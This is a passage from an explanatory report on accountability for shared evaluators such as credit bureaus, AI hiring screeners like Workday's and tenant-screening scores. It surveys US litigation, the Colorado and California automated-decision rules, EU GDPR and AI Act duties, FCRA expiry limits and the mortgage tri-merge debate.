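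Experian denies all this and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. The early rulings have mostly concerned whether the CFPB sued too late. The CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* describes how in May 2025 the court found some claims too old, but let the CFPB try to show that it had a tolling agreement, a promise not to count a certain period towards the deadline. Experian replied that a different company in its group, Experian Holdings, had signed the agreement. In August the court dismissed the older claims but let the CFPB amend its complaint again. In October it denied Experian's next motion to dismiss, so the case could go ahead. The two sides were still gathering evidence in 2026, and no court has yet decided whether Experian's investigations broke the law.

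The CFPB has kept the case going under leadership that has dropped many others. In February 2025 it abandoned a lawsuit against TransUnion over alleged deceptive practices. It had also approved an action against TransUnion similar to the one against Equifax, but settlement talks ended soon after the change of administration and the CFPB never brought the action.

Equifax had settled a few days before President Trump took office. The $15 million order also required the company to change how it handles disputes. According to Jacobs, Equifax agreed to improve its dispute website, avoid relying on faulty information from creditors, and stop automatically dismissing repeated disputes from the same person. It had about a year to make many of the changes and must comply for five years after that. The ban on automatic dismissals matters to people like Sheppard because someone with a good case may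 have to submit it several times before anyone reads it.

### Fewer complaints end in relief

People can also complain about a bureau through the CFPB, which forwards the complaint, requires a response and publishes data on how each company responded. A company can close a complaint with relief, for example by changing the person's report, or with only an explanation. Jacobs analysed these data up to February 2026 and found that Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 but in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate was fairly steady for several years, then began to fall in summer 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax had no similar decline.

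The bureaus blame the fall on the volume of illegitimate complaints, especially from credit repair companies. TransUnion added that it now sends third-party complaints without enough documents to another internal team. Illegitimate complaints surely lower the relief rate, but they can't easily explain the whole fall. If Experian had kept helping the same number of people, complaints about it would have had to increase more than twentyfold in a year to bring the rate from 20% to below 1%. Credit repair companies also had no obvious reason to file fewer illegitimate complaints against Equifax.

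Another explanation is that Experian and TransUnion made less effort once the CFPB stopped pressuring them, while Equifax was bound by its order. The earlier history fits this explanation. A CFPB analysis described in National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB* (2022) found that the three bureaus together reported relief in nearly 25% of the complaints it covered in 2019 but less than 2% in 2021. Their relief rates rose again after the agency publicly criticised them and issued guidance in 2022. However, Equifax is only one company, and its order did not specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB.

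These rates also do not show how often people succeed with ordinary disputes, because the bureaus do not publish the results. If a company moved complaints to its internal system and resolved them properly there, its relief rate would fall without anyone being worse off. Outsiders cannot check whether this has happened, and it will become harder to tell because in 2026 the CFPB added three notices that people must click through before filing a public complaint. The notices warn that a bureau may ignore the complaint if the person has not already disputed the error with it directly.

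Deletion also can't fix a record that is missing accurate information. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that ten years of mortgage payments had vanished from his credit history. Lenders then refused to refinance his home or car because his history was too short. The Act lets people dispute whether an entry is complete, but it doesn't require banks to report their accounts. After ProPublica contacted his mortgage company, Wells Fargo, the bank apologised and promised to investigate.

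### Colorado's right to a second look

Colorado and California have created rights to notice and correction for automated decisions, and these rights apply whether or not the vendor is a consumer reporting agency. Both sets of rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay Colorado's, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) confirmed the date for both.

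The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans and several other services. Ranking applicants can count as material influence, so a hospital that lets software decide whose résumé a recruiter reads first would probably have to comply. The hospital would have to tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice would be enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it would have to describe the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language.

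Ruth can then ask for the tool's name and version, its developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. The hospital has to provide these details only as far as the developer has supplied them, and it can withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. But if three employers name the same product, she will know her rejections may have a common cause. The FCRA's adverse action notice is better because it gives her the agency's name without her having to ask, and many people will not send a second request.

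Under the statute, Ruth can correct personal data that are factually wrong, such as a record that omits her four years in intensive care. But the statute does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", and it doesn't define "protected evaluations". If every fact about her is right and the tool still rates her a weak fit, she cannot make the hospital or the vendor change the rating.

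She can, however, ask a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn it, look at the original evidence, such as her résumé, and not simply defer to the tool. This right goes further than the FCRA, which gives a rejected applicant no right to a fresh decision even after she proves that the report was wrong. The review could also give Ruth a decision that does not come from the shared evaluator.

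The hospital has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 200 people apply for one post, it may argue that it cannot have someone reconsider 199 rejections. It might also have filled the post before Ruth asks. The attorney general has to adopt rules on these rights by the end of the year. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the first draft, from August, would have let people see the scores, rankings and inferences used about them. It would also have required a reviewer who was independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, and able to work without the tool's help. Fisher Phillips (2026) added that the draft would have made employers give specific reasons for a rejection, which some vendors' products may be unable to supply.

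The attorney general's department revised the draft rules in October, so some of this may change. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would have almost no time between the final rules and the start date. The department had promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber wanted a binding delay of at least twelve months.

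Enforcement of these rights may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The exception is a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the department $46,190 for the new law, assuming it would need two fifths of an extra position.

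### California's exception for hiring

California's privacy agency has issued rules that let people opt out of automated technology that a business uses for significant decisions about them. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. According to the National Law Review, the reviewer must consider whatever the person sends in support of the appeal and must know how to interpret the technology's output.

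But according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a separate exception means an employer does not have to offer an opt-out for hiring decisions if the technology works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Since the appeal is only a way to avoid offering the opt-out, such an employer need not offer Ruth an appeal either. The rules also cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and the underlying privacy act generally does not apply to non-profit organisations, which include many hospitals.

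Where the rules do apply, the employer must tell Ruth, if she asks, what it used the technology for, how its logic worked, what result it produced for her and how that result affected the decision. This is more informative than a credit score's key factors, provided the employer can get a meaningful account of the logic from its vendor. The privacy act also gives her a general right to correct inaccurate personal information. It counts some inferences as personal information, so she might try to dispute the score itself. But a business can refuse if it concludes that the information is more likely than not accurate, and Ruth would struggle to prove that an opinion about her suitability is inaccurate.

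| | FCRA | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the evaluation | Named in the rejection notice | Named on request, if the deployer has the information | No general duty to name the vendor |
| Wrong facts | The agency must investigate and correct or delete | The person can have them corrected | The person can have them corrected |
| An unfair score based on true facts | No right to change it | No right to change it, but a right to human review of the decision where commercially reasonable | Human appeal in some cases, usually not for hiring |
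| Where a correction takes effect | In all the agency's later reports | At the deployer that made the decision | At the business that made it and contractors holding its data |
| Who can enforce the right | Regulators, state attorneys general and the person | The attorney general | The privacy agency and the attorney general |

The row on where a correction takes effect matters most for a shared evaluator. If Ruth gets one Colorado hospital to correct her work history, SB 26-189 does not require the hospital to tell the vendor's other customers. If a reviewer there decides the tool underrated her, the next hospital's copy of the tool will underrate her again. She will have to wait for another rejection, ask for another review and make the same case to someone new. Credit bureau law, when it works, prevents this repetition by requiring the company that holds the shared file to correct it.

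## Who answers for the verdict: the maker or the user

Discrimination law and data protection law, unlike credit bureau law, mostly start from the decision about a person and hold whoever made it responsible. When a hospital rejects Ruth on the advice of AI software, the hospital can claim it only followed the software, and the vendor can claim it only supplied a tool. If courts accepted both claims, nobody would be responsible for the rejection.

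American law forbids intentional discrimination in hiring and housing, known as disparate treatment. It also forbids disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. Claims against the makers of evaluators usually concern disparate impact, because applicants can rarely show that a software company wanted to exclude them.

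### Workday as the employers' agent

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. It has more than 11,500 clients, including over 60% of the Fortune 500, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and has been hired for none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

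The federal laws against job discrimination cover employers, their agents and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was none of these. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024). She held that a company can be an employer's agent if the employer hands it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program carries it out. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, since he had alleged at most that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects.

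To explain where a vendor's responsibility ends, Lin described an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet program's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's software does take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

She also described a gap in liability that would open if vendors could not be agents. Suppose a vendor sells hospitals a tool that it knows rejects every graduate of a historically Black college. If the hospitals don't know this, they have not discriminated intentionally, so nobody is liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor counts as their agent.

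### What a hundred rejections can prove

Mobley could not say who got the jobs instead of him. Lin let the case continue anyway because Workday was the "common denominator" in his rejections. She compared this to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like him. His rejections across employers therefore counted as evidence against the evaluator they shared.

The inference is reasonable while the court must assume that the facts in the complaint are true, but it proves little without a baseline. If each application had an independent 2% chance of leading to a job, about 13% of people would fail all hundred times. Mobley's stronger allegation is that he never got past the first screening. If one applicant in ten normally gets past it, only about three people in 100,000 would fail a hundred independent screenings. But Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion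 applications through its software in the period at issue. With that many rejections, a few applicants would have had such a run by bad luck, and they are the people most likely to sue. A trial would need the results of all applicants, including those who did not sue.

### The nationwide age claim

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people have to choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020, if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and did not recommend them. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the person automatically. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in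 an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the two sides to work out which of these ratings count as a recommendation.

She excluded people whom the software had screened only on criteria the employer chose, because Workday then resembles the maker of the spreadsheet. Two older nurses could therefore apply through the same platform and get the same rejection email, yet only one could join the case, because of a setting neither can see.

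Workday objected that employers use its features in different ways, that applicants differ in qualifications, and that some plaintiffs had got interviews or job offers. Lin replied that the applicants all shared one central question, whether the AI puts older applicants at a disadvantage. If it does, they have competed on unequal terms and can ask for an order to stop the practice, even if they would not have got the job. Her decision was preliminary, and Workday can ask her to break up the collective once both sides have gathered evidence. In July 2025 she expanded the collective to include applicants screened by the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

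The collective action also depends on a disputed reading of the age discrimination law. Two appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot sue under it for disparate impact. Lin rejected that view in March 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If the Ninth Circuit later sides with Workday, the federal age claim will fail whether or not the software disadvantages older people.

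In June 2026 Lin ruled that California's employment discrimination law can cover Workday's screening even of people outside California who apply for jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, so the conduct took place in the state. Lin also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were, as the law firm Duane Morris explains in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. This approach suits shared evaluators because one state's law can cover the maker's conduct towards applicants everywhere.

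Nobody has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs now want to proceed as a class action, which would generally include people even if they do not sign up. The court will hear that request on 9 March 2027, according to Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (2026).

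### A landlord's filter and a company's score

Lin's distinction between a tool and a participant in the decision also helps explain two cases under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. One concerned CrimSAFE, a program that CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions used to search its database for applicants' criminal records. Each landlord chose which kinds of offence mattered and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges.

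In 2016 Carmen Arroyo wanted to move to a larger apartment in her building in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a severe brain injury, could live with her. The on-site property manager could see only that CrimSAFE had found a record, and told her that Mikhail's application had failed. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was later withdrawn. Mikhail could not move in for more than a year. Arroyo sued CoreLogic, arguing that CrimSAFE had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants.

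CoreLogic and the landlord, WinnResidential, each left the other to check the records. WinnResidential had said it did not know the facts behind such findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. But in its report, CoreLogic asked the landlord to verify that the records applied to the applicant and then to follow its own policies.

After a ten-day trial, a judge ruled that the Fair Housing Act did not cover CoreLogic. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reached the same result for a different reason in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (February 2026). It held that the Act excludes no type of company, but that a company is liable only if it directly causes someone to lose housing. WinnResidential had chosen the settings, decided which staff could see the records, and made the final decision. CoreLogic was therefore too remote from the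 refusal to be liable, even if it could foresee that landlords would reject people with records.

Arroyo had argued that making housing harder to get was enough. She also pointed out that CoreLogic could have stopped supplying old records and mere charges. The judges rejected both arguments, noting that federal law allows CoreLogic to report charges for seven years.

In the other case, *Louis v. SafeRent*, the maker supplied a score. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021 with good references and a housing voucher that would have paid much of her rent. SafeRent scored her 324, and the building's managers required 443. They told her they did not accept appeals and could not override the result. Louis and others alleged that the score gave too much weight to credit history and unrelated debts, ignored the voucher, and so had a disparate impact on Black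 and Hispanic applicants.

SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 a federal judge let the Fair Housing Act claims continue. The company settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It also agreed to generally leave its score out of reports on applicants with vouchers for five years, unless an independent organisation had validated the score.

The main difference between the two products is that SafeRent decided what its score measured and how much each item counted, while WinnResidential decided what CrimSAFE should look for. This may not fully explain the outcomes, because the SafeRent ruling came before anyone had tested the evidence, and a settlement sets no precedent. SafeRent could also have used the Second Circuit's reasoning to argue that the managers caused the refusal by requiring a score of 443 and allowing no exceptions.

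The Second Circuit's CoreLogic ruling is also in some tension with Lin's. The Second Circuit did not think a company was liable just because its product made housing harder to get, whereas Lin let older applicants continue because they had allegedly competed on unequal terms. The two rulings can coexist, since employment law expressly covers agents and Lin was deciding only who could join the case. Still, Workday will probably cite CoreLogic if it can show that employers made their own decisions.

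Ruth's hospital may use software that both filters and judges. Suppose the hospital tells it to reject anyone without a nursing licence, and the vendor's instructions to the model determine how much a career gap counts. The hospital would answer for the licence requirement. Under Lin's reasoning, the vendor could also be liable for how the software treats the gap. In June 2026 she allowed a claim that Workday's tools use gaps in work history as a sign of disability.

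### When the score is the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision that a machine makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit bureau makes such a decision when it sends a bank a score.

SCHUFA is Germany's leading credit bureau. After a bank refused a woman a loan because of information from SCHUFA, she asked the bureau about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal which factors it used or how much each one counted, because it considered them trade secrets. It also said that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to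 enter into a contract.

The judges wanted to close a gap like the one Lin described. If the court had held that only the bank made a decision, the woman could not have demanded that SCHUFA give her the explanation the GDPR requires for automated decisions. She could have asked the bank, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, a bureau whose score counts as a decision needs a specific legal basis for it, such as the person's explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards.

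A bureau's duties therefore depend partly on what its customers do. The same score could be a decision at a bank that rejects everyone below a certain mark, but only one piece of information at a bank whose staff weigh the whole application. SCHUFA responded to the judgment by saying that its customers generally considered its scores important but not decisive. A regulator could check this by counting how often banks lend to people with low scores.

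The ruling may not apply to every vendor of hiring software. The GDPR distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. SCHUFA was the controller of its own files, but a vendor that scores applicants solely on a hospital's instructions may be only a processor. The hospital would then be responsible for any automated decision.

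In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's software rated her creditworthiness as too low. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she had a right to know, in terms she could understand, how the software had used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

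This could help Ruth more than the key factors an American lender must give her, because it could show her whether she would have got the loan without the false $9,000 debt. A vendor that uses a language model could test how changing a detail of her résumé affects her score, though the test would not show why the change has that effect.

### Provider and deployer in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between maker and user in advance. What the Act calls the provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In hiring this is normally the screening vendor. The Act has separate rules for companies that train general-purpose models. Software that ranks job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness is "high-risk", which brings the heaviest duties:

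| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, examine the data for bias, document the system and assess whether it meets the requirements | Assign competent people to oversee it; for credit scoring, also assess its effects on fundamental rights |
| During use | Monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, watch for risks and tell the provider about them |
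| Records | Make the system log its operation automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| The person judged | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Tell people that it is using the system, and explain the system's role in a decision if they ask |

A hospital that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank nurses may become the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's duties as well as its own, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. This ensures that someone has the provider's duties even when the product is general-purpose, but a hospital would struggle to carry out many of them without the chatbot company's help.

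The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Providers of hiring software will then generally assess their own products, without an outside inspector.

### The federal retreat and the states' reply

Federal agencies in the United States have stopped helping to establish that makers are responsible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the job discrimination laws, had backed Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The Justice Department had supported Arroyo, arguing in 2023 that a screening company can be liable even if it does not make rental decisions, according to Law360's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental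 Property Solutions, LLC*.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. On 17 September the attorneys general of 14 states replied in joint guidance that disparate-impact liability remains valid and enforceable under state and federal law.

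The states are right that neither the order nor the memo repeals the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue. California's regulations expressly apply its discrimination law to automated hiring, while a Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 covers only intentional discrimination, as Epstein Becker Green explains. An applicant in Texas may still have a claim under federal law, or under California law if the vendor runs its software from California, but will probably have to pursue it without a federal agency's help.

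The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can demand records from employers. Without the agency's help, applicants have to obtain the evidence through their own lawsuits, which has been hard in the Workday case.

### Nobody may open all the files

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs must compare how the software treated older and younger applicants. One employer will often have too few applicants for this. Suppose a hospital's software recommends 25 of 50 younger applicants but only 19 of 50 older ones. A gap at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in four. If a hundred hospitals together had the same rates, with 5,000 applicants in each group, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance, but only the maker's systems hold the results from all hundred.

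Workday's systems do hold such results, but its standard contract leaves the rights to them with its customers. In May 2025 Lin thought Workday could probably get the data it needed to notify older applicants, because its contracts made an exception for court orders. A year later, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data as evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the exception did not give Workday control of the data, because Workday had no right to obtain it whenever it wanted.

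Because the data sit on Workday's servers, Lin then asked for a fresh look at whether Workday possessed them. In July 2026 the answer was again no. According to Strydom, each customer's data are in a separate, password-protected account that Workday's contracts forbid it to open freely. The plaintiffs therefore have to ask employers for the data one by one, and some employers have told them to ask Workday instead.

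Beeler also let Workday keep its bias tests confidential. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler held that Workday did not waive the privilege by publicly mentioning that it tests for bias. She did order Workday to produce the workforce figures it reports to the government, because it uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, but those figures cover only one employer out of thousands.

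Other rules give vendors a reason to publish their bias tests. California's regulations let agencies treat bias testing, or the lack of it, as evidence in a discrimination case. A vendor with good results may therefore disclose them, while one with bad results can try to withhold them as legally privileged. If so, published tests will make the industry look fairer than it is.

Advocacy groups could collect evidence from many applicants, but they may not be able to sue. In the CoreLogic case, the Second Circuit also held that a fair housing organisation had no standing, because spending money to investigate and oppose a company's practices is not an injury.

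A credit bureau does not have Workday's excuse, because it keeps the shared file itself. Pymetrics also kept applicants' results in its own database, which let Bommasani and colleagues follow the same people across employers. Workday's customers share an evaluator, but they have no common file that Workday may freely open. This arrangement protects applicants' privacy and stops one employer from seeing another's candidates.

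A regulator could keep those benefits by requiring the maker to run the same comparison inside every account and report only the totals. The maker would have to report them separately for each employer and position, because pooled figures can hide disparities, as they did at pymetrics. Contracts would also have to permit the comparison. Workday told Lin that it can look up the score its software gave an applicant if the customer consents, so getting permission seems to be a bigger obstacle than the technology.

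The EU's AI Act will require providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform in use, including data that deployers may supply. But it does not clearly oblige a hospital to tell the provider whom it interviewed or hired, so a contract like Workday's could leave a European provider without the figures it needs to detect discrimination.

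## Rules that stop a correct record from excluding someone for ever

Suppose Ruth really did stop paying a credit card in January 2020, after losing a job, and has paid every bill since. The bureaus report the old debt correctly, so she has nothing to dispute. Discrimination law won't help her either, unless the evaluator puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Yet every lender that reads her file can turn her down for the same reason. American credit regulation limits this in two ways. The FCRA makes most bad records expire, and mortgage lenders generally have to consult all three nationwide bureaus.

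### How long a bad record counts

Section 1681c of the U.S. Code, which GovInfo publishes with its amendment history, forbids consumer reporting agencies to include most negative items in a report once they reach a certain age:

| Item | Time limit | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 10 years | The court's order |
| Debt sent to a collector or written off | 7 years | 180 days after the borrower fell behind |
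| Civil suit, civil judgment or arrest | 7 years, or until the deadline for suing has passed if that is later | The date of entry |
| Paid tax lien | 7 years | The date of payment |
| Most other negative items | 7 years | Not specified |
| Criminal conviction | None | |

The seven-year period for Ruth's debt started at the end of June 2020, so credit bureaus must remove the debt from her reports by the end of June 2027. Because the date depends on when she fell behind, a collector that buys the debt in 2025 can't restart the period. Congress added this rule in 1996.

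The limit applies only to reports. Ruth may still owe the money, the bureau may keep the entry in its files, and the card issuer can refuse her a new card based on its own records.

Federal law also used to bar agencies from reporting a conviction more than seven years after the case ended or the person left prison or parole. Congress removed that limit in 1998, so federal law now lets an agency report a 60-year-old's conviction for a theft she committed at 19, though some states have stricter rules.

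Most of the time limits also don't apply when a report is for a job that pays $75,000 or more, or for credit or life insurance of $150,000 or more. Congress last raised these amounts in 1996, and prices have roughly doubled since. Many nurses now earn more than $75,000 and most new mortgages exceed $150,000, so the exceptions cover far more people than they once did. Agencies may still leave old items out of these reports, but the Act doesn't require them to.

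The time limits are a choice about how much a true fact should count, and Congress has changed the rules more than once. In 1978 it cut the limit for bankruptcies from fourteen years to ten. In 2018 it required the nationwide bureaus to leave out a veteran's medical debt for the first year, and permanently once the veteran has paid or settled it, if they know it is a veteran's medical debt.

Expiry gives someone like Ruth a fresh start, but it may disadvantage other borrowers. If an old default still makes another one more likely, lenders that can no longer see it will find it harder to tell Ruth from similar customers who have always paid, and may treat those customers as somewhat riskier.

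### Why a verdict is harder to expire

An expiry rule works on credit files because each bad record is a separate item with a date. Once the bureau drops Ruth's card debt, the debt no longer affects her score. But if a screening vendor deletes its low rating of her, the software will read the same résumé next time and probably give her a similar rating.

A law could require vendors to ignore certain old facts, such as a career gap that ended more than seven years ago. But a model can infer the gap from the dates of the jobs on either side, and hiding those dates would hide how much experience the applicant has. Someone would also have to decide which facts should expire, and a résumé contains many that might count against a person.

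Pymetrics let applicants replay its games after 330 days, which is something like an expiry rule. A regulator could generalise this by requiring vendors to offer a fresh assessment after a fixed period and forbidding them to use earlier ratings or rejections as evidence. This would stop one bad verdict from causing the next, but someone whom the model underrates every time would still need a different evaluator.

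### Three files and a middle score

Mortgage lenders have long used several sources for each borrower. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which both buy mortgages, require lenders to get a "tri-merge" report, which combines the files of all three nationwide bureaus. TransUnion says the files can differ because some creditors do not report to every bureau and the bureaus update at different times. TransUnion sells one of the three reports, so it benefits from the requirement.

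The lender then uses the borrower's middle score. Fannie Mae's *Determining the Credit Score for a Mortgage Loan* (2025) gives the example of a borrower with scores of 590, 605 and 648, for whom the lender uses 605. If only two scores are available, the lender must use the lower one, so a borrower with just the 590 and 605 would be assessed at 590.

Suppose three bureaus give Ruth scores of 700, 705 and 710. The second bureau then mistakenly adds another woman's debt to her file, which cuts its score by 85 points to 620. Her middle score falls by only five points, to 700, but a lender that used only the second bureau would judge her on the 620.

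If each bureau independently has a 5% chance of such a mistake, the number of reports and the rule for combining them both matter:

| Reports the lender gets | Score it uses | Chance that a serious mistake determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only score | 5% |
| Two | The lower score | 9.8% |
| Three | The middle score | 0.7% |

Under the present rule for two scores, two reports would be worse for Ruth than one. Averaging the scores would halve the damage from a mistake at either bureau. But the mistakes are not fully independent, since a bank that gets a payment wrong may send the same error to all three bureaus.

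Using the middle score does little to reduce the effect of Ruth's real card debt, because the debt probably appears in all three files. It also doesn't give her a second assessment, because every lender that sells to Fannie Mae works out the same middle score from the same files. The requirement makes the shared evaluator more accurate, but all these lenders still rely on it.

### The dispute over fewer reports

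The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA, 2022), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that lenders would move from three credit reports to two and would have to supply two new scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, with every loan. In January 2025 the agency postponed these changes indefinitely, according to FHFA's *Credit Scores*. That July it decided that lenders could choose between the old FICO score and VantageScore but must still get all three reports.

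The Mortgage Bankers Association wants to go further and let lenders use a single report for borrowers with strong credit. In *One Credit Report Is Enough*, its president, Broeksmit, cites research by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which found that one score predicts default about as well as the middle of three. *MBA presses FHFA to drop tri-merge credit report rule*, in National Mortgage News, reports that the association is considering scores of 700 and above, and that car lenders already use one report.

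CDIA, the bureaus' trade association, opposes the idea and has publicised a study by the consultancy Andrew Davidson & Co. that compared the three VantageScores of 245 million people. American Banker's *Dropping tri-merge reports hikes mortgage risk, paper claims* reports that 18% had at least one score 20 or more points from their middle score, and 7% had one at least 40 points from it. Among people scoring between 600 and 639, about a quarter had a score at least 20 points from their middle score.

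These findings are compatible. A score that is too high for some people and too low for others can still predict default well across a million loans, and lenders care mostly about the total. Ruth cares about her own score. The 18% overstates her risk from a single report, though. In each of those cases only one or two of the three scores are far from the middle one, so a lender that picked a bureau at random would be at least 20 points out for between 6% and 12% of people.

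People disagree about how much the requirement costs. Equifax put the price of a tri-merge report at about $60 in 2025, up from $21 in 2020, and pointed out that this was under 1.5% of closing fees. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that brokers said in January 2026 they were paying more than $200. In late October the FHFA was still considering the two-report option.

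Broeksmit concedes that a lender allowed to submit one report might get all three and send only the best, and he wants rules against this. If every lender did it, submitted scores would rise without anyone becoming a safer borrower, and mortgage buyers would presumably raise their pass marks. Ruth might still see the practice as a fair second chance.

### Rival scores from the same files

The government has moved faster on rival scores. In April, officials promised in FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) that competition would lower costs and help people who reliably pay rent. Since September, all lenders approved by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been able to use VantageScore. Fannie Mae found that 37% of the conventional applications created in its software that month included a VantageScore.

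A different formula can change a person's score considerably. Bolivar reports that an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. But the lender chooses which score to use, so Ruth is assessed with a different formula only if her lender wants to use one.

The two scores will also tend to agree, because both predict default from the same three files. Ruth's unpaid card lowers both, and so would a false debt. The three bureaus that keep those files also created VantageScore together. Competition between the scores may lower FICO's prices, but it gives borrowers much less than a second, independent assessment.

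Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published past VantageScores for tens of millions of loans, which researchers could use to measure how closely the scores agree. But the data cover only loans the two companies bought, so they leave out the people whom lenders rejected, who matter most for studying systemic rejection.

### The case for pluralism

Proposals for AI evaluators aim more directly at giving people several chances. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for these proposals. It builds on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place people must pass through to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it controls many opportunities and is hard to get around. It is legitimate if it has a good justification, such as accuracy.

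Fishkin imagines a society in which the only good life is a warrior's, and a single test at sixteen decides who becomes a warrior. Even if the test were accurate and every child got the same training, people whose talents lie elsewhere could still complain that there is only one way to succeed. Jain and colleagues conclude that a severe bottleneck needs loosening even if it is legitimate. Ruth needs this argument because she is no longer complaining that anyone has made a mistake.

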